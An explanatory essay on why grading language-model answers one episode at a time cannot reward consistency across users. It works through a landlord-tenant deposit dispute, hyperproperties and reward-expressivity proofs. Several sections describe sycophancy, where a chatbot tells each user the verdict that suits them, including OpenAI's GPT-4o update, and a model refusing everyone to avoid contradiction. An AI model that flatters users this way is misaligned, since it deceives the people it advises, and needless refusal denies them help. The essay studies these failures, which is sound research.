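# When AI answers pass separate checks but contradict each other

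## Episodes, separate grades and the question they raise

Companies that build AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly train and test them one answer at a time. A grader, which may be a person, another model or a short computer program, scores the model's answer to a request. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This catches faults that show in a single answer, such as a wrong sum or an ignored instruction. It is less obvious how it affects answers that are each acceptable alone but do not fit together. A set of answers is coherent if they could all be true, or all be honoured, together. Coherent answers can still be false, as they would be if a model told everyone that the earth was flat.

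Suppose a tenant moves out after three years, leaving a stain on the living-room carpet, and the landlord keeps half the deposit to pay for a new one. In separate conversations with the same chatbot, both describe the carpet honestly and in the same terms, and both ask who is at fault. The chatbot courteously tells the landlord that a stain like this goes beyond ordinary wear, that the deduction looks fair, and that it would be wise to keep the receipt. It tells the tenant, just as courteously, that such a stain is ordinary wear after three years and that the landlord should return the money, and it explains how to word the letter. The practical advice can reasonably differ, since the two people have different things to do next, but the replies contradict each other about whether the stain is ordinary wear.

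### Episodes, policies and grades

An episode is one self-contained interaction, from the prompt to the final answer. The model can use anything in the episode but has no access to other interactions. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a training environment that presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, gives a reward and "ends the episode". Episodes can be long. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how the company built its first openly released model, the median episode in the main reinforcement learning run took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. The landlord's and tenant's conversations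 are separate episodes.

A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a given prompt. It is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Because answers are drawn according to these probabilities, the landlord could ask the same question twice and get two different answers. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, and they are the only thing the landlord's episode and the tenant's have in common.

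A per-episode grade is a score $r(x, y)$ that depends only on the prompt and the answer of one episode.

### What the training methods add up

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, sorts the methods used after a model's initial training by what they teach and what judges the results. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form from examples. Preference tuning teaches taste, as measured by a learned judge. Training on checkable answers teaches judgment, as measured by a program, such as a test that runs the model's code.

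In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect a dataset $D$ of prompts with good answers and look for the weights that make those answers most probable:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The objective adds up the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded answer in each pair in the dataset, and training makes that total as large as possible. Each term contains one prompt and one answer. If one writer supplied a model answer for a landlord and another supplied one for a tenant, no term depends on whether the two writers agreed.

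The two other methods share a second objective. Here the model produces its own answers and a grade takes the place of the recorded ones:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{x\in D} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

For each prompt, this averages the grades of the answers the policy could give, weighted by each answer's probability, and then adds up those averages over all prompts. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains. The penalty compares the new policy with the starting model one prompt at a time, so the total is still a sum over separate prompts.

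The two methods differ in where $r$ comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it comes from a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgments. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give the preferred answer of each pair the higher score. Its training loss depends on the difference $r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$ between the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, with the same prompt $x$ in both terms. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the landlord's question would not change the loss. The rankings therefore carry no information about how an answer to the landlord should relate to an answer to the tenant. The labelers were also told, sensibly, to infer what the person who wrote the prompt intended, so each answer is graded from the standpoint of whoever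 asked. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the resulting problem as one in which a whole response counts as a single action with a single reward.

For checkable answers the grade is simpler still, 1 if the answer contains the correct result and 0 if it does not. Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. As *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, the algorithm draws several independent answers to one prompt, rewards each separately despite the "group" in its name, and then rescales the rewards within the group. If three of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct answer ends up with a score of about +1.29 and each wrong one with about −0.77. A positive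 score means the answer was better than average for that prompt. Because every answer in a group responds to the same prompt, the landlord's question can go through GRPO a thousand times without any of its answers being compared with an answer to the tenant's.

Because open-ended advice has no program to check it, Reflection AI used a judge model to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The judge used nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. The company cut each advice conversation to its first user message. It names "consistency" among its aims for helpful behaviour, but none of the nine attributes covers consistency between answers to different prompts.

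The landlord's answer would do well on that rubric. It is safe, addresses what the landlord wanted to know, covers the next steps, and is clear and polite without gushing. Correctness is the only real obstacle, and a small one, because these disputes depend on what counts as reasonable wear, and a three-year-old carpet is a borderline case. Without a photograph, the judge can find the landlord's answer defensible and, in another episode, find the tenant's answer defensible too. A stricter judge might mark both down for overconfidence, since the correctness attribute also covers whether an answer expresses its uncertainty appropriately.

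### Why developers keep episodes apart

The simplest reason is that the landlord and the tenant are separate users, and a chatbot that used one's conversation to answer the other would be leaking private information. Training data is also separated by user. OpenAI split the InstructGPT prompts into training and test sets by user ID, so no user's prompts appeared in both. A landlord and a tenant with separate accounts could easily have ended up in different sets.

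Comparing every pair of answers would also take far more work than grading each answer separately. Reflection AI trained on nearly a million tasks with checkable outcomes. The work of grading answers one by one grows in proportion to their number, but a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. Most of those pairs are unrelated and don't need comparing, but someone has to know which ones do.

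The way the computation runs also makes it harder to grade two episodes together. Reflection AI generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 processors. The attempts finished at very different times, and in about one training step in five, at least one of the contributing attempts had taken more than six hours. The company therefore kept updating the model while unfinished attempts were still running, and the text it trained on came, on average, from a version five updates old. A grade that needed two episodes would be delayed until the slower one finished, and the two answers might come from noticeably different versions of the model.

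Separate grades are also more consistent. One of Reflection AI's requirements for a good grading program is that it "always give the same reward for the same answer". A score for the landlord's answer that depended on what the tenant had heard would break that rule.

Much testing, like training, judges answers to each prompt separately. To rate its model's conversation, Reflection AI had a judge compare candidate models with six others on 455 open-ended prompts, and computed a rating from the verdicts. Each verdict compares two models on one prompt, so none compares one model's answers to different prompts.

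### Four questions

The question of whether separate grading leaves a model free to tell the landlord and the tenant opposite things combines several questions that need different kinds of evidence.

- Can separate grading fail to discourage it? This is a matter of mathematics: whether a policy that contradicts itself can collect as high a total as one that does not.
- Can separate grading encourage it? If an answer scores better when it pleases the person who asked, taking both sides may pay more than taking one.
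- Do models do it? That takes experiments, since a fault that training permits may still be rare.
- Could an evaluation see it? A test has to bring two answers together before it can find a contradiction between them, and its designers have to say beforehand which answers ought to agree.

The answers can differ. An objective might do nothing to prevent contradiction, yet models might still turn out coherent, for instance because they absorbed a fairly orderly picture of the world from their training text. Models might also contradict themselves often while every published score looks good.

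### Two views of the cause

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault to specifying behaviour point by point. It argues that many failures lie in how answers relate to each other, so developers should write those relations into the training objective. A better grader alone would not solve this. Even the best housing lawyer in the country, grading the landlord's answer, would not know what the tenant had been told. One can also prove that a sum of separate grades cannot select for agreement itself.

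The opposing view is that better grades and broader training could make a model's answers consistent. The same weights produce the answers given to the landlord, the tenant and millions of other people, so whatever they encode about carpets and fair wear is available in all of those episodes. If graders reward accuracy and punish false confidence, and if the prompts are varied enough, the easiest way to score well everywhere may be to treat the same facts in the same way every time. The model would then become coherent without anyone training it specifically for coherence. Even Pres and colleagues allow that this may happen at scale.

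If better grades are enough, contradictions between the landlord's answer and the tenant's should become rarer as graders improve, even though nobody compares the two answers. If pointwise specification is the cause, some contradictions should remain however good the graders become.

OpenAI's best-known mishap of this kind fits the second view fairly well. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, so that its answers shifted towards what the user seemed to believe or want. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts and fuelled anger, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main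 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI treated this as a problem of badly chosen grades, and held that "better and more comprehensive reward signals" make better models. A supporter of the first view would point out that a thumbs-up is also a per-episode grade, and that the landlord and the tenant would each have given one to their own answer even though the two answers contradicted each other.

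Some direct evidence also suggests that more capable models are more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases, in settings that included screening patients for kidney disease and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers it had not been fitted to. For highly capable models, this number ranked those answers with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Concordance was much lower for less capable models. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) also concludes from the literature that coherence improves with scale and with explicit training for coherence.

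Breadth of training seems to matter as well. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each and counted the incompatible positions in the replies. Leading models averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models trained further on one narrow kind of data contradicted themselves far more. One trained on insecure computer code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Mixing ordinary data back in restored coherence, which is encouraging, but the researchers tried it in only two cases. Their questions also did not come from any particular person, whereas the landlord and the tenant each stand to gain or lose money depending on the reply.

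Graham and colleagues themselves say it is disputed whether coherence rises with capability. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether models' preferences shift in the expected direction when an option becomes gradually better or worse, and found them less coherent than earlier researchers had concluded. Reasoning before choosing helped more than size. In one family, the smallest model scored 58.2% when it reasoned first, while two larger models that answered without reasoning scored 54.1% and, for the largest, 41.3%.

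## What makes a set of answers incoherent

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers, while Graham and colleagues counted the incompatible positions a model took on one question. Both are reasonable measures of coherence, but neither explains why the landlord and the tenant have reason to complain when two debaters who each asked for an essay do not. Explaining the difference requires a more precise definition, and computer scientists who check programs for faults have worked out most of what that definition needs.

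### Properties of one run and of several

A run, or trace, is one execution of a program from start to finish. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. Anyone can check a run from its log alone, by looking for a file read followed by a network write. Such a rule is a trace property, and a program obeys it if every one of its runs does.

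Some rules can't be checked from a single log. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that must reach its goal by the shortest route. A log of one run shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether a shorter route was available. Clarkson and Schneider gave the name "hyperproperties" to requirements on a whole set of runs. A trace property $P$ is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty $H$ is a set of sets of runs. If $T$ is the set of all runs a program can produce, the program satisfies $P$ when $T \subseteq P$ and satisfies $H$ when $T \in H$. Each run can therefore be checked against $P$ separately, but $H$ has to be checked against the whole set.

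The classic case is non-interference, a security rule that Goguen and Meseguer formulated in 1982: secret inputs must make no difference to what an ordinary user sees. Suppose a company's computer holds salaries and also prints a staff phone list. If a change in someone's salary changes the order of the list, the list leaks information, although either version looks innocent alone. Finkbeiner (2021), in *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, states the rule for any two runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$, a secret input $h$ and a public output $o$. Slightly simplified, it reads:

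$$\forall \pi\, \forall \pi' :\quad \big(i_\pi = i_{\pi'} \text{ for every input } i \neq h\big) \;\Rightarrow\; o_\pi = o_{\pi'}$$

The formula has to refer to two runs at once. Linear temporal logic, a standard language for such rules, can describe only one run at a time, so *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) extends it to cover several.

Two runs are enough to prove a leak if they share the same visible inputs up to some point and differ in their outputs there, as Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2019) explain in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*. This makes non-interference, in the form above, a 2-safety property. A hyperproperty is $k$-safety if any violation can be shown with at most $k$ runs and no further runs could undo it. Ordinary safety rules, such as the one about network writes, are the case $k = 1$. For larger $k$, Clarkson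 and Schneider imagine a system that stores a secret in $k$ pieces and must never, over all its runs, give out every piece. For other hyperproperties, no finite set of runs can prove a violation. If a service promises an average response time of under a second across all its runs, no finite number of slow responses proves that it broke the promise, since enough fast ones could still bring the average down.

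An episode can count as a run, just as *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (2019) treats a single input and its output as a run one step long. The landlord's and the tenant's episodes together then form a violation with $k = 2$. Neither episode shows the violation alone, and later, better answers can't remove it. The asker's identity corresponds to the secret input, except that it may properly affect some of the output. The model may use it to choose practical advice, but not to decide whether the stain is ordinary wear.

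Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a $k$-safety property of a system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of it running side by side. In the deposit dispute, a grader who read both answers together could mark the pair as a single answer.

### Declared relations

Someone still has to specify which answers to compare and how they must be related. Software testers face the same problem when nobody knows a program's correct output, and since 1998 they have had a method for it called metamorphic testing. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) illustrates the method with the sine function, for which $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$. If a program's results for $x$ and $\pi - x$ differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug. The tester can detect it without knowing the correct value for either input.

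Pres and colleagues write the rule for language models in the same form. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be prompts and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the model's answers to them:

$$R(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; S(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

A declared relation pairs a relation $R$ between prompts with a relation $S$ that the answers must satisfy whenever $R$ holds. A model breaks it only when $R$ holds and $S$ fails. In the deposit dispute, $R$ holds when both prompts describe the same carpet and tenancy in the same terms and ask who is at fault. $S$ holds when the answers agree on whether the stain is ordinary wear, whatever they say about receipts and letters. Sometimes the rule for the answers depends on details in the prompts. It is then useful to have a more general form, a single relation over inputs and outputs together, as in the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language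 Models* (2026).

Coherence itself can now have an exact definition. For each episode, let $C(x, y)$ be the set of possible situations in which everything the answer asserts is true and everything it promises happens, reading the answer in the light of its prompt. A set of answers is coherent if at least one situation belongs to all of these sets:

$$C(x_1, y_1) \cap \dots \cap C(x_n, y_n) \neq \emptyset$$

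The two answers about the carpet are incoherent because no situation makes the same stain both ordinary wear and more than ordinary wear. Nobody can list every possible situation for a paragraph of housing advice, so in practice testers declare relations that should hold between answers and check those instead. These checks can flag answers that have no real fault. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier research and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three models. On average, the models failed 18% of the tests. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the difficulty of applying the method to language. For instance, an automatic synonym swap can change what a sentence means, and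 then $R$ does not hold.

### Four kinds of incoherence

The dispute over the carpet is a case of *one question in two framings*. Pres and colleagues describe sycophancy as a case where $R$ picks out prompts that mean the same but reveal different user preferences, and $S$ requires answers that mean the same. The framings need not involve anyone's interests. Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a sentence about a man playing implied that he was performing. GPT-4 answered that the sentence did not settle the matter, but when they paraphrased the input, it answered that the sentence did imply he was performing. The first answer was right, since he could have been playing at home, but one could see that the answers clashed without knowing which was right.

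*Logically linked questions* can get conflicting answers even when no two of the questions are the same. Suppose a model says in one episode that a stain is ordinary wear, in another that landlords may never charge for ordinary wear, and in a third that this landlord may charge for the stain. Any two of these answers could be true together, but all three could not, so a test that compares answers only in pairs would miss the contradiction.

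The wording of $S$ needs care. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned the supposed fact that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then say it is false that his era fell in Japan's feudal period. Their general rule is that contradictory statements must receive contradictory answers. Taken literally, that is too strict. "The landlord caused the stain" and "the tenant caused the stain" may both be false if the removal men did it, so the rule should only forbid calling both true.

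*Probabilities of linked events* are a separate kind because a single forecast of 60% is not true or false in the way a statement about a stain is. Suppose the dispute goes to an arbitrator, and the model tells the landlord there is a 60% chance of a decision wholly in the landlord's favour and tells the tenant there is a 70% chance of one wholly in the tenant's. At most one of these can happen, so the probabilities cannot coherently exceed 100% in total, but they add up to 130%. For forecasts, the "situations" in the definition are probability distributions, and a set of forecasts is coherent if one distribution could yield all of them. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes generating the events from a common list of outcomes, such as combinations of rain and sun in two cities, so that the links between them are known in advance. Incoherent probabilities also let someone place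 bets that profit whatever happens, which gives a way to measure how incoherent they are.

*Promises and recommendations* can clash without disagreeing about any present fact. Suppose a letting agent's chatbot can allocate parking at a building with two spaces, and it promises a space to each of three tenants. The agent could keep any two of these promises, but not all three. With $m$ spaces, it takes $m + 1$ episodes to prove that the chatbot has promised too much. Every violation therefore has a finite proof, but no single $k$ covers buildings of every size. Clarkson and Schneider found the same with secrets split into any number of pieces. Recommendations can clash in this way too, as when a chatbot tells every tenant in a tower block to book the lift for nine o'clock on the same Saturday.

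### Falsehood, chance and context

A coherent set of answers may be wholly false, as when a model tells everyone the earth is flat. Metamorphic tests of ordinary software have the same limit. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, notes that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. A sine program that returned zero for every input would pass the test above. Andrews similarly notes that forecasts can be coherent but badly matched to how often events happen, or well matched on many events but still incoherent.

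If two factual answers contradict each other, at least one is false, although the contradiction doesn't show which. So a model whose factual answers were all true would also be coherent, which is part of the appeal of simply improving the grades. But a grader can enforce truth only where it can check the truth, and it may not be able to do that for a borderline carpet.

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a strict requirement called observational determinism, under which runs with the same public input must look the same to an observer. Because chatbots' answers vary by chance, almost any chatbot would fail this requirement when asked the same question twice, if only by choosing different words. $S$ should therefore compare the answers' claims, not their wording. The claims can also vary by chance, so the landlord could still ask the same question twice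 and get opposite verdicts.

Suppose every answer gives a clear verdict, and let $p$ be the probability that the model calls the stain ordinary wear when the landlord asks, and $q$ the probability when the tenant asks. One answer to each of them conflicts with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two answers to the same person conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$ for the landlord and $2q(1-q)$ for the tenant. Subtracting the average of those two figures from the conflict rate between the landlord and the tenant leaves

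$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5, the landlord and the tenant get conflicting verdicts half the time, but so does one person who asks twice, so who is asking makes no difference. If $p$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.9, their verdicts conflict 82% of the time, compared with 18% when one person asks twice. The difference of 64 percentage points comes from who asked. Even when a conflict is random, someone has been told something false. But a single conflicting pair proves only that those two answers are incoherent. To show that the model treats landlords and tenants differently, a tester has to estimate $p$ and $q$ from many samples, so the evidence is statistical, as it is for the average response time. Cho and colleagues did not find random variation to be a major concern in their own tests.

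A contradiction inside one conversation is easier to deal with. If the model tells the tenant in its first reply that the stain is ordinary wear and in its fifth that it is not, the whole contradiction is in one episode, so $k = 1$ and a per-episode grade can penalise it. But the grader has to read the whole conversation, and Reflection AI's judge could not because the company had cut each conversation to its opening message.

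Answers often ought to change with context, and the scheme allows for this by stating in $R$ what must stay the same. Pres and colleagues say that users who have chosen the same principles should get answers that agree in substance, while users with different principles may get different answers wherever those principles diverge. They add that users should state or agree to the principles themselves, and that a model should not infer them from attributes such as race. Testers have to settle $R$ before they see the answers. Prompts always differ in some way, so testers who could add conditions afterwards could excuse any contradiction.

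### Hard cases

A landlord might report that the carpet was new and the stain is the size of a dinner plate, while the tenant reports an old carpet and a faint mark. If the model blames the tenant when answering the landlord and clears the tenant when answering the tenant, it doesn't break any relation that requires the same facts, because the two prompts give different facts. *GenMorph* (2023) makes the same point about software, where a relation covers only inputs that meet its input condition. One answer assumes the carpet was new and the other assumes it was old, so both can be correct. It would be better for the model to state that condition in its answer, because a landlord who shows the tenant a flat verdict will not show the prompt that produced it. A different relation still requires the model to judge by the same standard whoever supplies the facts. A tester can check this by presenting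 the landlord's description as the tenant's.

*The law of two countries* is simpler. One country may require the landlord to prove damage, and another may require the tenant to disprove it. Two answers that each follow the local law are coherent, and a relation that requires the same country in both prompts does not apply. But if neither prompt names a country and the model guesses, perhaps from the language, two people in the same city who write in different languages could get opposite answers about one dispute. Those answers would violate the relation for translated questions. The model could avoid this by asking where the flat is or stating which law it has assumed.

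Suppose a landlords' association and a tenants' union each ask a model for a persuasive essay on who should pay for stains. The model can write both essays without asserting both conclusions, so a relation that required the conclusions to agree would be badly chosen. Declaring a narrower relation for facts would be reasonable. The essays would break it if they cited the same survey of deposit disputes but gave different figures for the same result, since readers will take the figures as true whatever they think of the argument.

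When a model has *an assigned role*, Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within it, because it is not clear that probabilities should agree across roles. A model that plays the landlord's lawyer and then the tenant's therefore violates no coherence relation by arguing both sides, but it would violate one if it contradicted itself between episodes as the landlord's lawyer. This exemption is easy to abuse. If a letting agent's hidden instructions told the chatbot to act as the landlord's advocate, a tenant who thought the advice was neutral would be no better off because the chatbot had been assigned a role. The exemption seems fair only when the person reading the answer knows about the role.

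A model may be right to change its answer when it gets new evidence. Suppose it first says, from a description alone, that the tenant is probably responsible for a stain. In a later episode, the tenant adds a dated photograph showing the stain on the day they moved in, and the model says they are not responsible. This reversal does not break a relation that holds the evidence fixed, because the evidence has changed. But if the tenant adds only "I'm certain this isn't my fault", the evidence is the same, and a reversed verdict does break the relation. Testers can also specify which way an answer may move. For example, a photograph showing that the stain was there at move-in should never make the model more inclined to blame the tenant.

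In the last case, the model answers the landlord and *refuses the tenant*, saying only that it cannot help. A bare refusal makes no claim about the carpet, so it cannot contradict anything, and the pair is coherent by the definition above. The pair may still violate a declared relation that demands more than coherence, such as equal treatment, which requires that two requests differing only in the user's background both receive an answer or both receive a refusal. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) counts fairness among the hyperproperties because it cannot be checked on a single input. If the model had told the tenant that it never comments on deposit disputes, its answer to the landlord would contradict that claim.

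A model that refused everybody would treat everyone equally and never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues foresee a milder version of this problem, in which training for consistency makes a model too cautious to say anything that could conflict. They would therefore either combine such training with ordinary rewards for being helpful and specific, or apply it afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

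## Why separate grades cannot select for agreement

Separate grading can fail to discourage contradiction. The proof is short, but its assumptions about training are open to dispute.

### The argument in steps

Training adjusts the model to increase a total score that has one term for each prompt, so the term for the landlord's prompt does not depend on the answer the model gives the tenant.

Now assume that a policy can set its answer probabilities for each prompt without affecting those for any other prompt. It then maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. Each term is an average of grades, which is highest exactly when every answer with nonzero probability earns the top grade. So if $o(x)$ is the set of top-scoring answers to prompt $x$, a policy is optimal if and only if its answers to each prompt $x$ all come from $o(x)$.

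Any mix of answers from optimal policies is therefore also optimal. For example, a policy can give the landlord one optimal policy's answer and the tenant another's, and still be optimal. It can also choose at random between the two policies' answers to each prompt. Suppose a developer would accept either verdict on the carpet, provided both people hear the same one. The developer would accept a policy that tells both people the stain is ordinary wear, or one that tells both it is more than ordinary wear. If both policies are optimal, so is one that tells the landlord the stain is more than ordinary wear and tells the tenant it is ordinary wear.

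Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in a more general form in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They consider programs, called policies, that move through a series of states and choose an action in each, with a reward that depends only on the current step. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some such reward if and only if it consists of exactly the policies that keep to some list of allowed actions, with at least one action allowed in each state. To show that every such list has a matching reward, they assign 0 to allowed actions and −1 to all others. For the converse, they use the fact that all optimal policies assign the same long-run value to each action in a state, so the allowed actions are the ones with the highest value.

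For a chatbot, a prompt is a state and an answer is an action. The task "always give the same verdict" fails the condition. The landlord's list and the tenant's list must each include both verdicts, because each of the two consistent policies uses one of them. But those lists also allow the policies that contradict themselves. Skalse and Abate's example of a task that fails the condition is "always go in the same direction".

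Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already used a version of that task to show that some goals have no matching reward. Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions. The designer wants the program to take a different action in each state and doesn't mind which action goes with which state. Any reward that makes both of those policies optimal also makes the two policies that repeat one action optimal. The carpet example has the opposite goal, since two people ask, there are two possible verdicts, and the verdicts should match.

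Abel and colleagues also tried a looser standard, under which the acceptable policies need not tie for first place as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable one. This rescues some goals, but not agreement about the carpet. Let $W$ stand for "ordinary wear" and $D$ for "damage beyond ordinary wear", and let $T(W, D)$ be the total grade of a policy that tells the landlord $W$ and the tenant $D$. Then

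$$T(W,W) + T(D,D) = T(W,D) + T(D,W)$$

because both sides add up the same four grades. Whatever the grades are, the two consistent policies have the same average total as the two contradictory ones, so they cannot both beat both of them.

A developer can still get agreement by rewarding only one verdict, such as "ordinary wear", in both episodes. The only optimal policy is then a consistent one. Skalse and Abate note that for any policy that gives a fixed answer in each state, there is a reward that makes it the only optimal policy. But this approach requires someone to decide the verdict for this carpet and for every other carpet users might ask about.

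### Why a wish for agreement is unusual

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) connects examples like these with the independence axiom, one of the standard conditions for describing someone's preferences by an average score. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which works out exactly which preferences a sum of rewards can express, explains the axiom with food. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. The chocolate is the same in both, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

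Wanting the verdicts to match breaks this rule. Whether the tenant hears "ordinary wear" or "damage", the developer would rather the landlord heard the same. The preferred answer to the landlord therefore depends on the other half of the mixture, the tenant's answer. This need not be irrational. Independence is plausible for a coin toss because only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody gets both the chocolate and the apple. The landlord and the tenant both get their answers, and may compare them.

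Miura shows that using two scores instead of one, each with a minimum the policy must reach, can single out the pair of policies in the two-state example. The same method almost works for the carpet. One score gives +1 for telling the landlord "ordinary wear" and −1 for telling the tenant the same, the other score does the reverse, and both totals must be at least 0. The consistent policies score 0 on both, while each contradictory policy scores −1 on one of them and fails.

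However, a policy that tosses a fair coin in every episode also averages 0 on both scores, and it contradicts itself half the time. Any minimums that accept both consistent policies must also accept this one, because its averages lie exactly halfway between theirs. Miura proves that such limits can never exclude a policy whose averages lie between those of acceptable ones.

### Four policies for one carpet

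With two people and two verdicts, there are four policies that always give the same person the same answer. The table adds up each policy's grades under three grading methods. In the middle column, the users grade the answers they receive. Each user gives 1 to an answer that supports them and 0.6 to one that doesn't, since a landlord who is politely told he is wrong may still find the explanation useful.

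| What the policy does | Either verdict earns 1 | Each user grades | The grader knows it is ordinary wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells both "ordinary wear" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Tells both "damage" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Tells each what suits them | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Tells each the opposite | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

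If the grader finds either verdict defensible, as a careful judge might with a borderline carpet, all four policies score 2, so contradiction neither raises nor lowers the total. A penalty for contradiction would break the tie, but it would depend on both answers and so would no longer be a per-episode grade.

Something else then decides which policy the model ends up with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty for drift, when nothing limits how the policy can answer each prompt:

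$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training favours high grades more strongly. The penalty leaves only one optimal policy, so free recombination no longer applies, but each prompt's answers still depend only on that prompt's grades and the starting model. If two answers to a prompt have the same grade, training doesn't change their relative probabilities. Suppose the starting model gives the verdict "ordinary wear" to 20% of landlords and 80% of tenants who describe this carpet. A landlord and a tenant then get conflicting verdicts 68% of the time. If both verdicts are graded 1, that figure is still 68% after training.

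When the users grade, the contradictory policy scores higher, at 2.0 against 1.6. Under the formula, a model that starts out giving each verdict half the time would shift towards pleasing whoever asks. With $\beta = 5$, the gap of 0.4 between the grades multiplies the odds of the welcome answer by about 7.4, so each person hears it 88% of the time. Conflicting verdicts rise from 50% to 79%. Experiments would be needed to show how far real user approval has this effect.

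In the last column the grader knows the truth, and the consistent, correct policy scores highest. The answers agree because the same fact decides both grades. This is the strongest case for the view that better grades are enough, and it doesn't require a perfect grader. Suppose the stain really is ordinary wear, and half of each grade measures accuracy and half measures the user's approval. Telling the landlord the unwelcome truth scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Telling him what he wants to hear scores 1 if the grader misses the error and 0.5 if the grader catches it. Honesty therefore scores better on average as long as the grader catches more than 40% of such errors. That may be easy with a clear photograph, but harder with only a written description of a borderline stain.

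### Coherent graders can set incoherent targets

So far each grader has judged one answer alone. Many developers combine several people's opinions, which can produce contradictions even if each person is perfectly consistent.

Suppose three graders consider whether the stain appeared during the tenancy, whether it is more than ordinary wear, and whether the tenant owes money for it. They all agree that the tenant owes money exactly when the answer to each of the first two questions is yes.

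| | Appeared during the tenancy? | More than ordinary wear? | Tenant owes money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | yes | yes | yes |
| Grader B | yes | no | no |
| Grader C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each grader's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In their example, one majority finds that a contract was valid and a different majority finds that the defendant's conduct breached it, but only one of the three judges thinks the defendant is liable.

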